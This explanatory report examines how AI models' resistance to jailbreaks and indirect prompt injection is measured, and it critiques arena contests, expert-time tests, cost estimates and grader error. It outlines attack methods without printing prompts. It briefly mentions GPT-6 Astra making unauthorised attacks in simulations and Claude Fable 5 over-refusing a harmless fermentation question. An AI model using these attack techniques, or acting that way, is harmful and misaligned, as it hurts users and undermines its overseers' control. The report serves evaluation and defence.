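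Gray Swan runs public contests, which it calls arenas, where anyone can try to make AI models misbehave. In spring 2025 it held one with UK AISI, with $171,800 in prizes. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025).

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how an arena works, describing a later contest with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. Each of the contest's 41 scenarios put an AI agent partway through an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing a bug. The contestant wrote text for one place that an outsider might control, such as the body of an email, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In 32 scenarios, the attack counted only if a program confirmed the action and a language model judged that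 the agent's reply gave the user no hint of it.

Contestants knew more than most real attackers would. They saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked the AI companies to turn off any separate filters. But the agent took only one turn, so a contestant couldn't build on its reply within the same conversation.

Attackers succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the two GPT-5 models were among the more resistant. These rates average over every attempt, including beginners' failures, so a skilled attacker could do much better, although Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because the attackers had so much information. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, contestants succeeded at least once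 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

### From a live contest to a fixed benchmark

After that contest, Gray Swan built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, sampling up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. The 1,810 attacks it used to test GPT-6 Astra came from later arenas, held in the first quarter and April of 2026. OpenAI describes these attacks as curated but doesn't give the selection rule, so the earlier method is only a guide to how Gray Swan chose them.

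Selecting attacks this way can make a model look weaker or stronger than it did in the contest. Every attack in the set has worked at least once, so the set is harder than a typical batch of attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 2,679 attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of them, five times its rate in the contest. But nobody adapts a replayed attack to the model under test, which can make that model look stronger. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easily the weakest model in the live contest, yet two others did worse in the replay.

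The difficulty of a set of attacks also depends on which models they first beat. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen model worked on Opus. Weak models had been beaten more often, so the benchmark contained many more attacks on them than on strong models. A strong new model could therefore score well by resisting attacks that were never a serious threat to it.

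Attackers adapt to the models while an arena is running, but reusing their collected attacks on another model is a static test. The attacks used on Astra were at least four months old when OpenAI published the result, and nobody had written them for Astra. OpenAI may also have seen some of them before. After the earlier contest, Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models to help it improve those models. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained Astra on any arena attacks.

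Gray Swan tries to keep its tests current by holding new contests, and it keeps most of the successful attacks private. Another contest, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), published the attacks it collected, so other researchers can reuse them, but developers can also train on them.

### Why 8.5% and 0.21% can both be right

On the 1,810 attacks, Astra's estimated failure rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines this rate as the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, averaged across scenarios, and also plots it for 1 and 10 attempts. OpenAI doesn't give the formula, but the standard estimator described earlier would produce a figure of this kind.

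Suppose a scenario has a set of 40 attacks, and one of them works on Astra. The chance of picking that attack at random is 2.5% with one attack, 25% with 10 different attacks, and 37.5% with 15. If none of the 40 works, the chance is zero at any number of attempts. An average of 8.5% could then mean that nearly a quarter of scenarios have one working attack each, or that one scenario in twelve fails almost every time. If OpenAI's estimate works this way, an "attempt" is a draw from a fixed collection, which is very different from a person learning from a failure and trying again.

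Against GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, so it failed on 0.21%. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | GPT-Red test | Gray Swan benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Source of attacks | A program that OpenAI also used to train Astra | People in public contests |
| Can the attacker adapt to Astra? | Yes | No |
| Scenarios | OpenAI's own | Coding, computer-use and tool-use tasks from the arenas |
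| What the rate counts | Single queries | Scenarios, with 15 attempts at each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra's failure rate | 0.21% | 8.5% |

Much of the gap comes from the number of attempts. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts can't be more than 15 times the average chance per attempt, so Astra's average failure rate per attempt on the Gray Swan attacks must be at least 8.5% divided by 15, or about 0.57%. That is still nearly three times its failure rate against GPT-Red. The remaining gap could exist because Astra was familiar with GPT-Red, because the scenarios were different, or because Gray Swan's set contains only attacks that had already worked on some model.

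Astra was more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol in both tests, but its failure rate was 18 times lower than Sol's against GPT-Red and only about three times lower against Gray Swan's attacks. Some of this difference may come from how failures were counted, because a scenario that fails on a third of tries is almost as likely to fail at least once in 15 attempts as one that always fails. The difference would also arise if training against GPT-Red helped most against GPT-Red's own attacks.

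Neither figure predicts how often attackers will succeed against real users. TechRepublic made this point about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 results, which came from attempts in test environments.

### Gray Swan's private tests

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public website with results for 78 model releases on 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Two of the benchmarks measure how well models resist jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The table shows the estimated chance that a single attack attempt succeeds against models released in November 2026.

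| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These benchmarks still separate the GPT models from Gemini 4 Neon. The two GPT models differ by only 0.4 points on biology, which could easily be chance unless the test is very large.

The 2.9% here and the 8.5% on the injection benchmark don't show that Astra resists jailbreaks better than injections. The figures cover different models and threats, and the first allows one attempt while the second allows 15. Over 15 independent attempts, the 2.9% could rise to as much as 36%, depending on how evenly the risk is spread across requests.

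Keeping the items private doesn't make the test adaptive, and it prevents outsiders from checking whether the items are realistic or the grading is fair.

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject too. Its *Latest News* page advertises its security products and names OpenAI and Anthropic among the users of its platform. Andy Zou, one of the company's researchers, argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that static benchmarks create a false sense of security, and makes the case for arenas instead. The re-tests of published defences support his argument, but it also favours a service his company sells.

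### How long an expert team needs

UK AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. When it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had found one for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information that was about as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The best-defended systems had nevertheless become much harder to break. In tests of biological misuse, the institute compared two unnamed leading models released six months apart. The first was broken in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

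This is strong evidence that safeguards can improve, but it compares only two models in one heavily defended area. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break.

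Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". A team can be lucky, and it gets better with practice. If the same team takes longer each year despite becoming more skilled, the rise in hours understates the improvement in the safeguards. The hours also measure only the time to the first discovery. Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, the next person may need only minutes, as the 10-minute result shows.

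A model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it resists attack. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from the spring 2025 arena. GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to companies' investment in measures such as extra training and separate filters.

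Dziemian and colleagues found a similar result in the later arena, but they compared only 13 models. With so few, a correlation of that size could reflect a fairly strong link or none. Within Anthropic's Claude family, the more capable models did resist attacks better. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that more capable models are automatically safe, but not to show that capability has no effect.

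### UK AISI's tests of GPT models

The institute tested GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking before the model's release in April 2026. OpenAI reports in its system card that the testers needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. This result can't be compared directly with the seven-hour one, because that test concerned biology.

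OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked. Other outside experts ran separate tests, and the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that they had found and OpenAI had verified. This shows that OpenAI fixed the known weaknesses, but it is little evidence of how the safeguards would handle new attacks.

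UK AISI also tested GPT-5.6's safeguards, and OpenAI covers that work in its own card. UK AISI's list of posts up to October 26, 2026 has none devoted to the jailbreak resistance of a GPT model released after GPT-5.5. Its September post on GPT-6 Astra is about the model's own unauthorised attacks in simulations. The listed posts therefore give no figure for how long experts took to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra to compare with the earlier figures.

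The institute's testers sometimes have far better access than an ordinary attacker. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, showed them the reasoning of its monitoring models and turned off some protections so that they could test others separately. Such access helps a team find weaknesses quickly, and an outsider attacking the finished product would probably need longer.

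### Skill, effort and luck

A few skilled people find much of what turns up in a contest. In the arena that Dziemian and colleagues studied, one attack worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and one person wrote all 63 versions of it. If that person had not taken part, several models might have looked noticeably safer.

Gray Swan's November 2026 contest shows the same unevenness on a larger scale. According to Gray Swan, only 1,179 of its 4,508 participants broke any model at all. Attacks on GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, succeeded in 0.3% of attempts. The contest received 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. If Terra received an average share, people broke it roughly 650 times.

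This contest counted each message from a user as an attempt, whereas the earlier one counted each conversation. A lower rate in this contest could therefore come from the change in counting, but it could also come from smaller prizes, less experienced contestants or harder scenarios.

Contests are hard to repeat for the same reasons, and even individual attacks don't always work twice. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same GPT and Claude models, up to half of the attacks failed. The team could run each attack only once per model, so chance could have had a large effect on the results.

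More effort would probably have found more failures, since successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest. Some of these were variations on attacks that had already worked, so the steady rate doesn't mean that contestants kept finding new weaknesses.

Human testing can also be partly automated. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI's team using a program to send thousands of prompts to a model that had refused a request. The hours of expert work the institute reports may therefore include much automated searching.

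### Has OpenAI's attacker overtaken people?

In the comparison mentioned earlier, OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. The test covered only indirect prompt injection against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI ran it on an internal copy of the arena that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

OpenAI's human figure of 13% is hard to reconcile with the original contest. Dziemian and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest share of scenarios with at least one successful attack, at 35%. GPT-5.1's share should therefore have been at least 35%, although the model joined partway through and its figure covers only the second of the two main waves. OpenAI must have counted differently, or used a different set of scenarios or a different group of attempts. For instance, it may have replayed the contestants' attacks on its own copy of the model, where many could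 have failed the second time.

People and GPT-Red also attacked under different conditions. People could choose among 13 models without knowing which was which, and GPT-5.1 received fewer attempts than most, while GPT-Red could concentrate on one target. GPT-Red may well be the stronger attacker on this test, but the gap of 84% to 13% probably exaggerates its lead. In the 500-participant contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people as a group beat a different attack program, so the result depends on the program and on how many people take part.

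People and GPT-Red sometimes find the same weaknesses. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of direct injection that worked on GPT-5.1 95% of the time or more, and now works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. An indirect version of the same idea had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified among the contestants' attempts.

Some attacks that people wrote in early 2026 still worked on Astra, even after OpenAI had trained it against GPT-Red. An automated attacker can therefore succeed in more scenarios than human attackers do and still miss weaknesses that humans find. OpenAI says human testing is too slow to supply the number and variety of attacks it needs for training, but it plans to keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

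## Independent audits that price an attack

Auditors can measure how hard a model is to break by the hours of expert work required, though Davies considers this measure rough. They can also estimate how much money or computing power an attacker would need. Such estimates can separate models with similar attack success rates, because a success rate after ten attempts doesn't show whether the attacker needed all ten. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published estimates of what it costs to break four leading models. It found dozens of cheap attacks on two of them and none on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is some of the best outside evidence that a GPT model's high robustness scores can reflect real robustness.

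### Risk at different levels of effort

Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models. They count the arithmetic operations an attack uses and plot a risk-compute curve, which shows the share of harmful requests that have succeeded at each level of average compute used per request.

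Suppose an attacker tries ten harmful requests on each of two models, repeating each request until the model answers it. Every attempt takes 5 trillion operations. Model A answers six of the requests on the first attempt and never answers the other four. Model B answers six on the tenth attempt and the other four on the twentieth.

| Attempts allowed per request | Success on A | Average operations on A | Success on B | Average operations on B |
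|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5 trillion | 0% | 5 trillion |
| 10 | 60% | 23 trillion | 60% | 50 trillion |
| 20 | 60% | 43 trillion | 100% | 70 trillion |

A test that allows ten attempts gives both models the same score. An attacker limited to one attempt per request would do far better against A, but an attacker allowed 20 would do better against B. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise each curve by the computing needed to reach a 50% success rate, which is 5 trillion operations for A and 50 trillion for B. By that measure B looks ten times as strong, even though it is weaker than A at larger budgets, so evaluators need the whole curve.

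The team drew such curves for small open models with up to 8 billion parameters. It used three attacks: fixed templates, an attacker model that rewrote its prompt after each reply, and a gradient attack with full access to the model. All three succeeded on every request against one model with no safety training, but the gradient attack needed 6.4 times as much computing as the templates to reach a 50% success rate.

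The team compared a small Qwen model with a version that had received extra safety training. Against the attacker that rewrote its prompts, their curves crossed, with the original model more robust at small budgets and the safety-trained version more robust at larger ones. Against the gradient attack, the extra training raised the final success rate from 36% to 67%.

An attacker who can choose will use the attack that works with the least computing, so a model can be easy to break even if one attack on it needs a lot. The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computing to reach a 50% success rate on the largest of three Qwen models as on the smallest, while the templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Part of even the 2.8-fold increase arises because a larger model uses more computing for every answer.

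Counting operations is less useful for a hosted GPT model. OpenAI runs the computers and charges customers by the amount of text, so a price in dollars better reflects what an attacker would pay.

### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the price of attacking GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most of which came from published research, code repositories and online forums. They adapted this material because companies tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate publicly.

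The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The team tested all 1,500 on every model through the companies' paid APIs, so the tests covered their filters as well as the models.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one area. To save money, the team first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it worked on fewer than four. A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests would pass that screen about 97% of the time, so the screen should have removed few universal jailbreaks. The team then tested the remaining jailbreaks on 24 more requests, and finally on the full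 set of 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |

Expert guidance helped even more than the counts suggest, because the expert chose only half as many attacks. The share of attacks that were universal rose from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini. A skilled attacker could therefore expect to pay much less for a universal attack than the average cost of finding one at random. The expert's attacks mostly did best in areas where random ones had already succeeded, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

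The $58 and $278 figures are the total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Because a real attacker may need only one, Timm and colleagues also estimated the average cost of finding and confirming a first jailbreak in a particular area. They multiplied the price of a query by the number of queries needed to test one attack and the number of attacks the person would have to try. They also adjusted for near-duplicates, since ten variations on one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

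By this method, a first jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini in every area except biology, where random search found none for either model. The figures depend heavily on how the attacker works. An attacker who skipped the cheap screen and tested every attack in full would pay about $6,200 instead of $581 for Gemini in cybersecurity. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

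FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It reports that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every area tested, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, even among the expert's attacks.

### How finding nothing gives a minimum cost

The $14,000 figure comes from the same arithmetic that sets an upper limit on a failure rate after a clean test. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn attacks is a universal jailbreak, then with 95% confidence no more than about 3 in 1,000 of all the possible combinations are. Someone drawing attacks at random would have to test at least 333 of them, on average, to find one. For a clean test of n attacks,

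minimum average cost ≈ (n / 3) × cost of testing one attack

The exact figure given by Timm and colleagues is $14,200, which implies about $43 for each attack tested, leaving aside their adjustment for near-duplicates.

This is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay less. If exactly 3 attacks in 1,000 were universal, someone who tested 100 would spend about $4,300 and have a 26% chance of finding one. Timm and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that an attacker "will have to spend" at least $14,200.

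The limit also depends on the size of the test. If the team had run ten thousand attacks and found nothing, the limit would have risen to about $142,000, although the model would have been no stronger. The limit also can't be used to rank the two models that resisted the attacks, because the team reports the same $14,200 wherever it found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology.

The prices AI companies charge also affect these estimates. If two models had identical weaknesses but one cost twice as much per query, the more expensive one would look twice as secure.

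### Evidence that a high score can be real

The same attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks against two other companies' flagship models, so outdated attacks don't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score, though they often explain perfect scores on fixed tests. The previous versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also resisted all 1,500 attacks, so its result is unlikely to be a fluke of one release.

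Grading errors are also an unlikely explanation. The automated grader missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks in a check against human labels, but people found none in 100 of GPT-5.5's answers after a second review. The test settings didn't favour GPT-5.6 Sol either. It ran at a medium reasoning level in the first screen, while Grok and Gemini ran at their highest, and more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

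Together, these results are strong evidence that some high robustness scores reflect real robustness. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attacks that still worked on its competitors.

The results also suggest which safeguards helped. When the team sent the requests without a jailbreak, Google's system blocked 97% to 100% of those about biology before Gemini answered. It blocked at most 3% in each of the other four areas, where random attacks succeeded. OpenAI's system blocked most requests about biology and cybersecurity at this stage, but almost none about chemical weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted attacks in that area, so early blocking can't be the whole explanation.

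Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has changed position partly because of such progress. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave described working on adversarial robustness for a decade and doubting for most of that time that anyone would solve the problem. Gleave now thinks defenders have the advantage in one important case, which is preventing a model from giving detailed help with harmful requests over several messages. A jailbroken model, unlike a fooled image classifier, has to understand the harmful request and write thousands of words of coherent help without any monitor detecting it.

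Some of this strength may come from restrictions that also affect ordinary users' harmless requests. All 360 requests in FAR.AI's test were harmful, so the test can't detect a system that blocks too much. Gleave gave an example from Claude Fable 5, which treated a question about how sake is fermented as a biology risk and passed it to a less capable model.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a model must have reasonable safeguards that stop known or easily discovered combinations of these jailbreaks from reliably producing dangerous help. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several companies already use, so a model that doesn't meet it lacks protection its developer could have added. Meeting the standard doesn't certify that a model is secure.

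The main reason is that the test is static. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks like those that broke the published defences, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. It also withheld some other attacks. Gleave thinks a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks, and UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5's pre-release hacking safeguards supports this view.

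The three-quarters threshold excludes smaller failures. An attack that worked on 70% of requests in every area would count as a failed jailbreak, even though someone planning a single crime may need only one answer. With no attack, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a harmful answer to one of the 360 requests in at least one of ten tries, according to the automated grader. That could be a grading error, but even if the failure was real, a measure of universal jailbreaks would not count it.

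The dollar figures cover the companies' usage fees for someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the time needed to build one and the risk that the company closes the attacker's account. FAR.AI points out that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices. An outsider without the toolkit might pay more, and an expert with an adaptive attack might pay less.

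The test will also get easier because FAR.AI gave the AI companies an unredacted report before publication so they could fix the weaknesses. This makes the attacks less useful for testing the companies' next models. The July results predate the newest models on Gray Swan's tracker. FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear and raise the standard over time.

### An audit of three Claude models

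Claude Fable 5 looks less robust when tested on a much broader set of requests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from harassment to cybercrime. The paper is the current version of *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*. It adds Fable 5.1 and changes the panel of AI graders that confirms each successful attack, so its figures differ from those in earlier versions.

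| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed disguises succeeded only 97 times in almost 94,000 attempts. The gap between them and adaptive search is somewhat smaller than the success rates suggest, because Franco tried six disguises on each request and counted every attempt separately, whereas a whole search counted as one attempt. Even if every successful disguise against Opus 4.8 worked on a different request, the disguises would have worked on only 1.0% of requests, compared with 8.5% for adaptive search.

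The search's success may also depend less on adaptation than its name suggests. Against both Fable models, more than half of the successes came at the first step, when an attacker normally has no replies to learn from. Good wording and several parallel tries may therefore explain much of the result. The search went only three steps deep, so the study doesn't measure how many more requests would succeed in a longer search.

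Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models, but it did worst on both attacks that Franco ran against all of them. The size of the decline is uncertain, partly because the models differed in how often they replied. Across those two attacks, Fable 5 gave a non-empty answer to 56% of attempts and Fable 5.1 to 76%. Counting only the attempts that drew a reply, adaptive search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, so much of Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search came from not answering. A blank reply still stops an attacker, so the lower figures in the table, which count every attempt, are the right ones for judging security.

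Second, Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both attacks by a similar factor, but the rate for a single rewording rose 18-fold and the rate for adaptive search rose less than twofold. This argument is weak, because the quality of the attacker's writing may matter most when the attacker has only one try. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so.

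The newer model was better in at least one area. On requests that would endanger children, the success rate of adaptive search fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. This drop can't be due to a stronger attacker, which would have raised the rate. An overall ranking of versions would hide this improvement.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, while Franco got harmful answers to 5% of requests. These results are compatible because FAR.AI was looking for one reusable attack that would unlock most of a dangerous subject, while Franco's attacker could write a new prompt for each request. Franco's requests also covered many milder harms, for which companies may have built weaker safeguards. A universal jailbreak can therefore be hard to find even when a single harmful answer is easy to get. Franco didn't test any GPT model, so the 5% figure can't be applied to GPT-5.6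 Sol, but FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak doesn't rule out that single harmful answers are easy to get from that model too.

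## Whether a counted success or failure means what it says

Franco and FAR.AI both relied on AI graders to decide which answers were harmful. A grader can count a harmless or useless answer as a success for the attacker (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). When a model resists almost every attack, even a small false-positive rate can account for most of the counted successes.

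### How grading errors distort a score

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and 5 succeed. The grader catches all 5 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 995 answers as successes, or about 10. The test then reports about 15 successes, two-thirds of them false, which gives a success rate of 1.5% instead of the true 0.5%. If the developer fixed every real weakness, the reported rate would fall only to 1.0%.

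Chouldechova and colleagues give the general rule. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags.

Timm and colleagues compared FAR.AI's grader with human labels for 600 attempts and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those rates held everywhere, the grader would overstate any true attack success rate below about 9% and understate any rate above it. The measured rate would be 2.3% if no attacks succeeded and 39% if half did.

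However, the grader missed 33% of successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If it missed a third of successes for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on all the biology requests would appear to work on only 67% of them, which, without a correction, is below the three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's failure to find universal jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than GPT-5.6 Sol's clean result in cybersecurity.

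Grading errors can also make two equally robust models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each of two models succeed half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. But it counts more failed attacks as successes on one model and misses more successful attacks on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. Evaluators therefore need to know how often a grader makes each kind of error on each model, because its overall accuracy can hide these differences.

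### How StrongREJECT scores usefulness

The crudest graders look for standard refusal phrases and count every answer without one as a successful attack. Souly, Lu and colleagues argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that such methods greatly exaggerate how well attacks work. They tried to reproduce an attack that had reportedly succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4, and found that the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

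Their benchmark, which OpenAI's system cards used through the GPT-5 period, has 313 harmful requests with factual answers that a person could check. A language model judges whether each answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness gets 0.75 and 0.25 on the new scale, for a score of 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a rambling answer with the lowest rating on both scales. The formula doesn't directly measure correctness, so a detailed, convincing answer can score highly even if it is wrong.

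The researchers compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated the success of attacks by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. Phrase matching also tended to rank attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

Souly and colleagues found one reason why attacks counted as successes can produce useless answers. Of the 37 attacks they tested, those that were best at overcoming refusals tended to make answers worse. GPT-4o did worse on harmless exam questions when the researchers applied these attacks to them. A model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, also gave less useful answers under these attacks. But some attacks worked well without making answers worse, and in UK AISI's later tests,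 jailbroken systems were about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a jailbroken answer is useless.

### Rankings that depend on the definition of success

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven small open models with 250 prompts each. A simple rule counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least 50 characters and no listed refusal phrase. A language model also classified the answers as harmful, partly harmful, refusals or confused. The table shows the attack success rate under three definitions.

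| Model | Phrase and length rule | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the weakest model under the first definition and the strongest under the last. Much of the change came from the phrase list, which contained only straight apostrophes, so the rule counted at least 49 of the model's refusals with curly apostrophes as successes. Without those 49, its success rate would have been about 21%.

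The faulty rule distorted the ranking, but the study doesn't establish the correct order. Nobody had validated the language-model grader against human labels, and it read only the first 500 characters of each answer. The grader was also one of the seven models being tested. In a preliminary check, a non-expert found far less harm than the grader did.

The definition of success can also change which attacks look strongest. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack on three small models. One kind ranked first under phrase matching, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under a grader that used StrongREJECT's criteria, with 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers to this attack and found that 31 merely restated the request. Another attack had a 0% success rate under a trained classifier and 37.3% under the StrongREJECT criteria. Determining which grader is right requires reliable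 human labels.

### Attacks that exploit the grader

Many automated attacks use a grader's scores to decide what to try next, so they may find harmless answers that the grader marks as harmful. Sampling many answers can also turn up such errors by chance, as calculated earlier. OpenAI's warning about high attacker budgets concerns this problem.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined five attacks on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one automated grader had flagged as harmful. It then tested four other graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. Because the study left out answers that the first grader had cleared, many of them obvious refusals, this result mainly shows how graders handle difficult cases, not how often they are wrong overall.

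In one comparison of five attacks, an attack that made up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They corrected the rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful. This may lower the rate too much when a request has several flagged answers, since the attacker needs only one of them to be harmful.

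Grading errors can also make a defence look better than it is. Rando and colleagues describe a system that screens its answers with the same model that grades the test. It would block every answer that model flags as harmful and get a perfect score, but any harmful answer the model misses would still reach the user.

### Human checks and panels of graders

Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none exploited the scoring, which makes their high success rates more credible. But reading only the counted successes can't reveal successes that the grader missed. In the example of 1,000 attempts, a person could find the false positives by reading about 15 answers. If the grader had missed one real success, reading 100 of the other answers at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding it.

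Another safeguard is to require several graders to agree, as Franco did. If three graders each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, and their mistakes were independent, all three would flag only one harmless answer in a million. But their mistakes may overlap. For some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Requiring agreement also means missing more real successes. If three independent graders each caught 76% of them, all three would catch the same one only 44% of the time.

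Human labels also depend on the instructions given to the labellers. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the answer would have failed in practice. StrongREJECT was designed to measure how much an answer would help the attacker. Two careful people using these standards could disagree about the same answer without either making a mistake.

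### Why rates from two papers are hard to compare

Even with a perfect grader, two papers can report different success rates because they count success differently. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one attack succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first attack counted as a success if any of 392 answers to a request succeeded, while the second had only one answer per request. With 392 answers, even a 1% chance per answer makes at least one success very likely.

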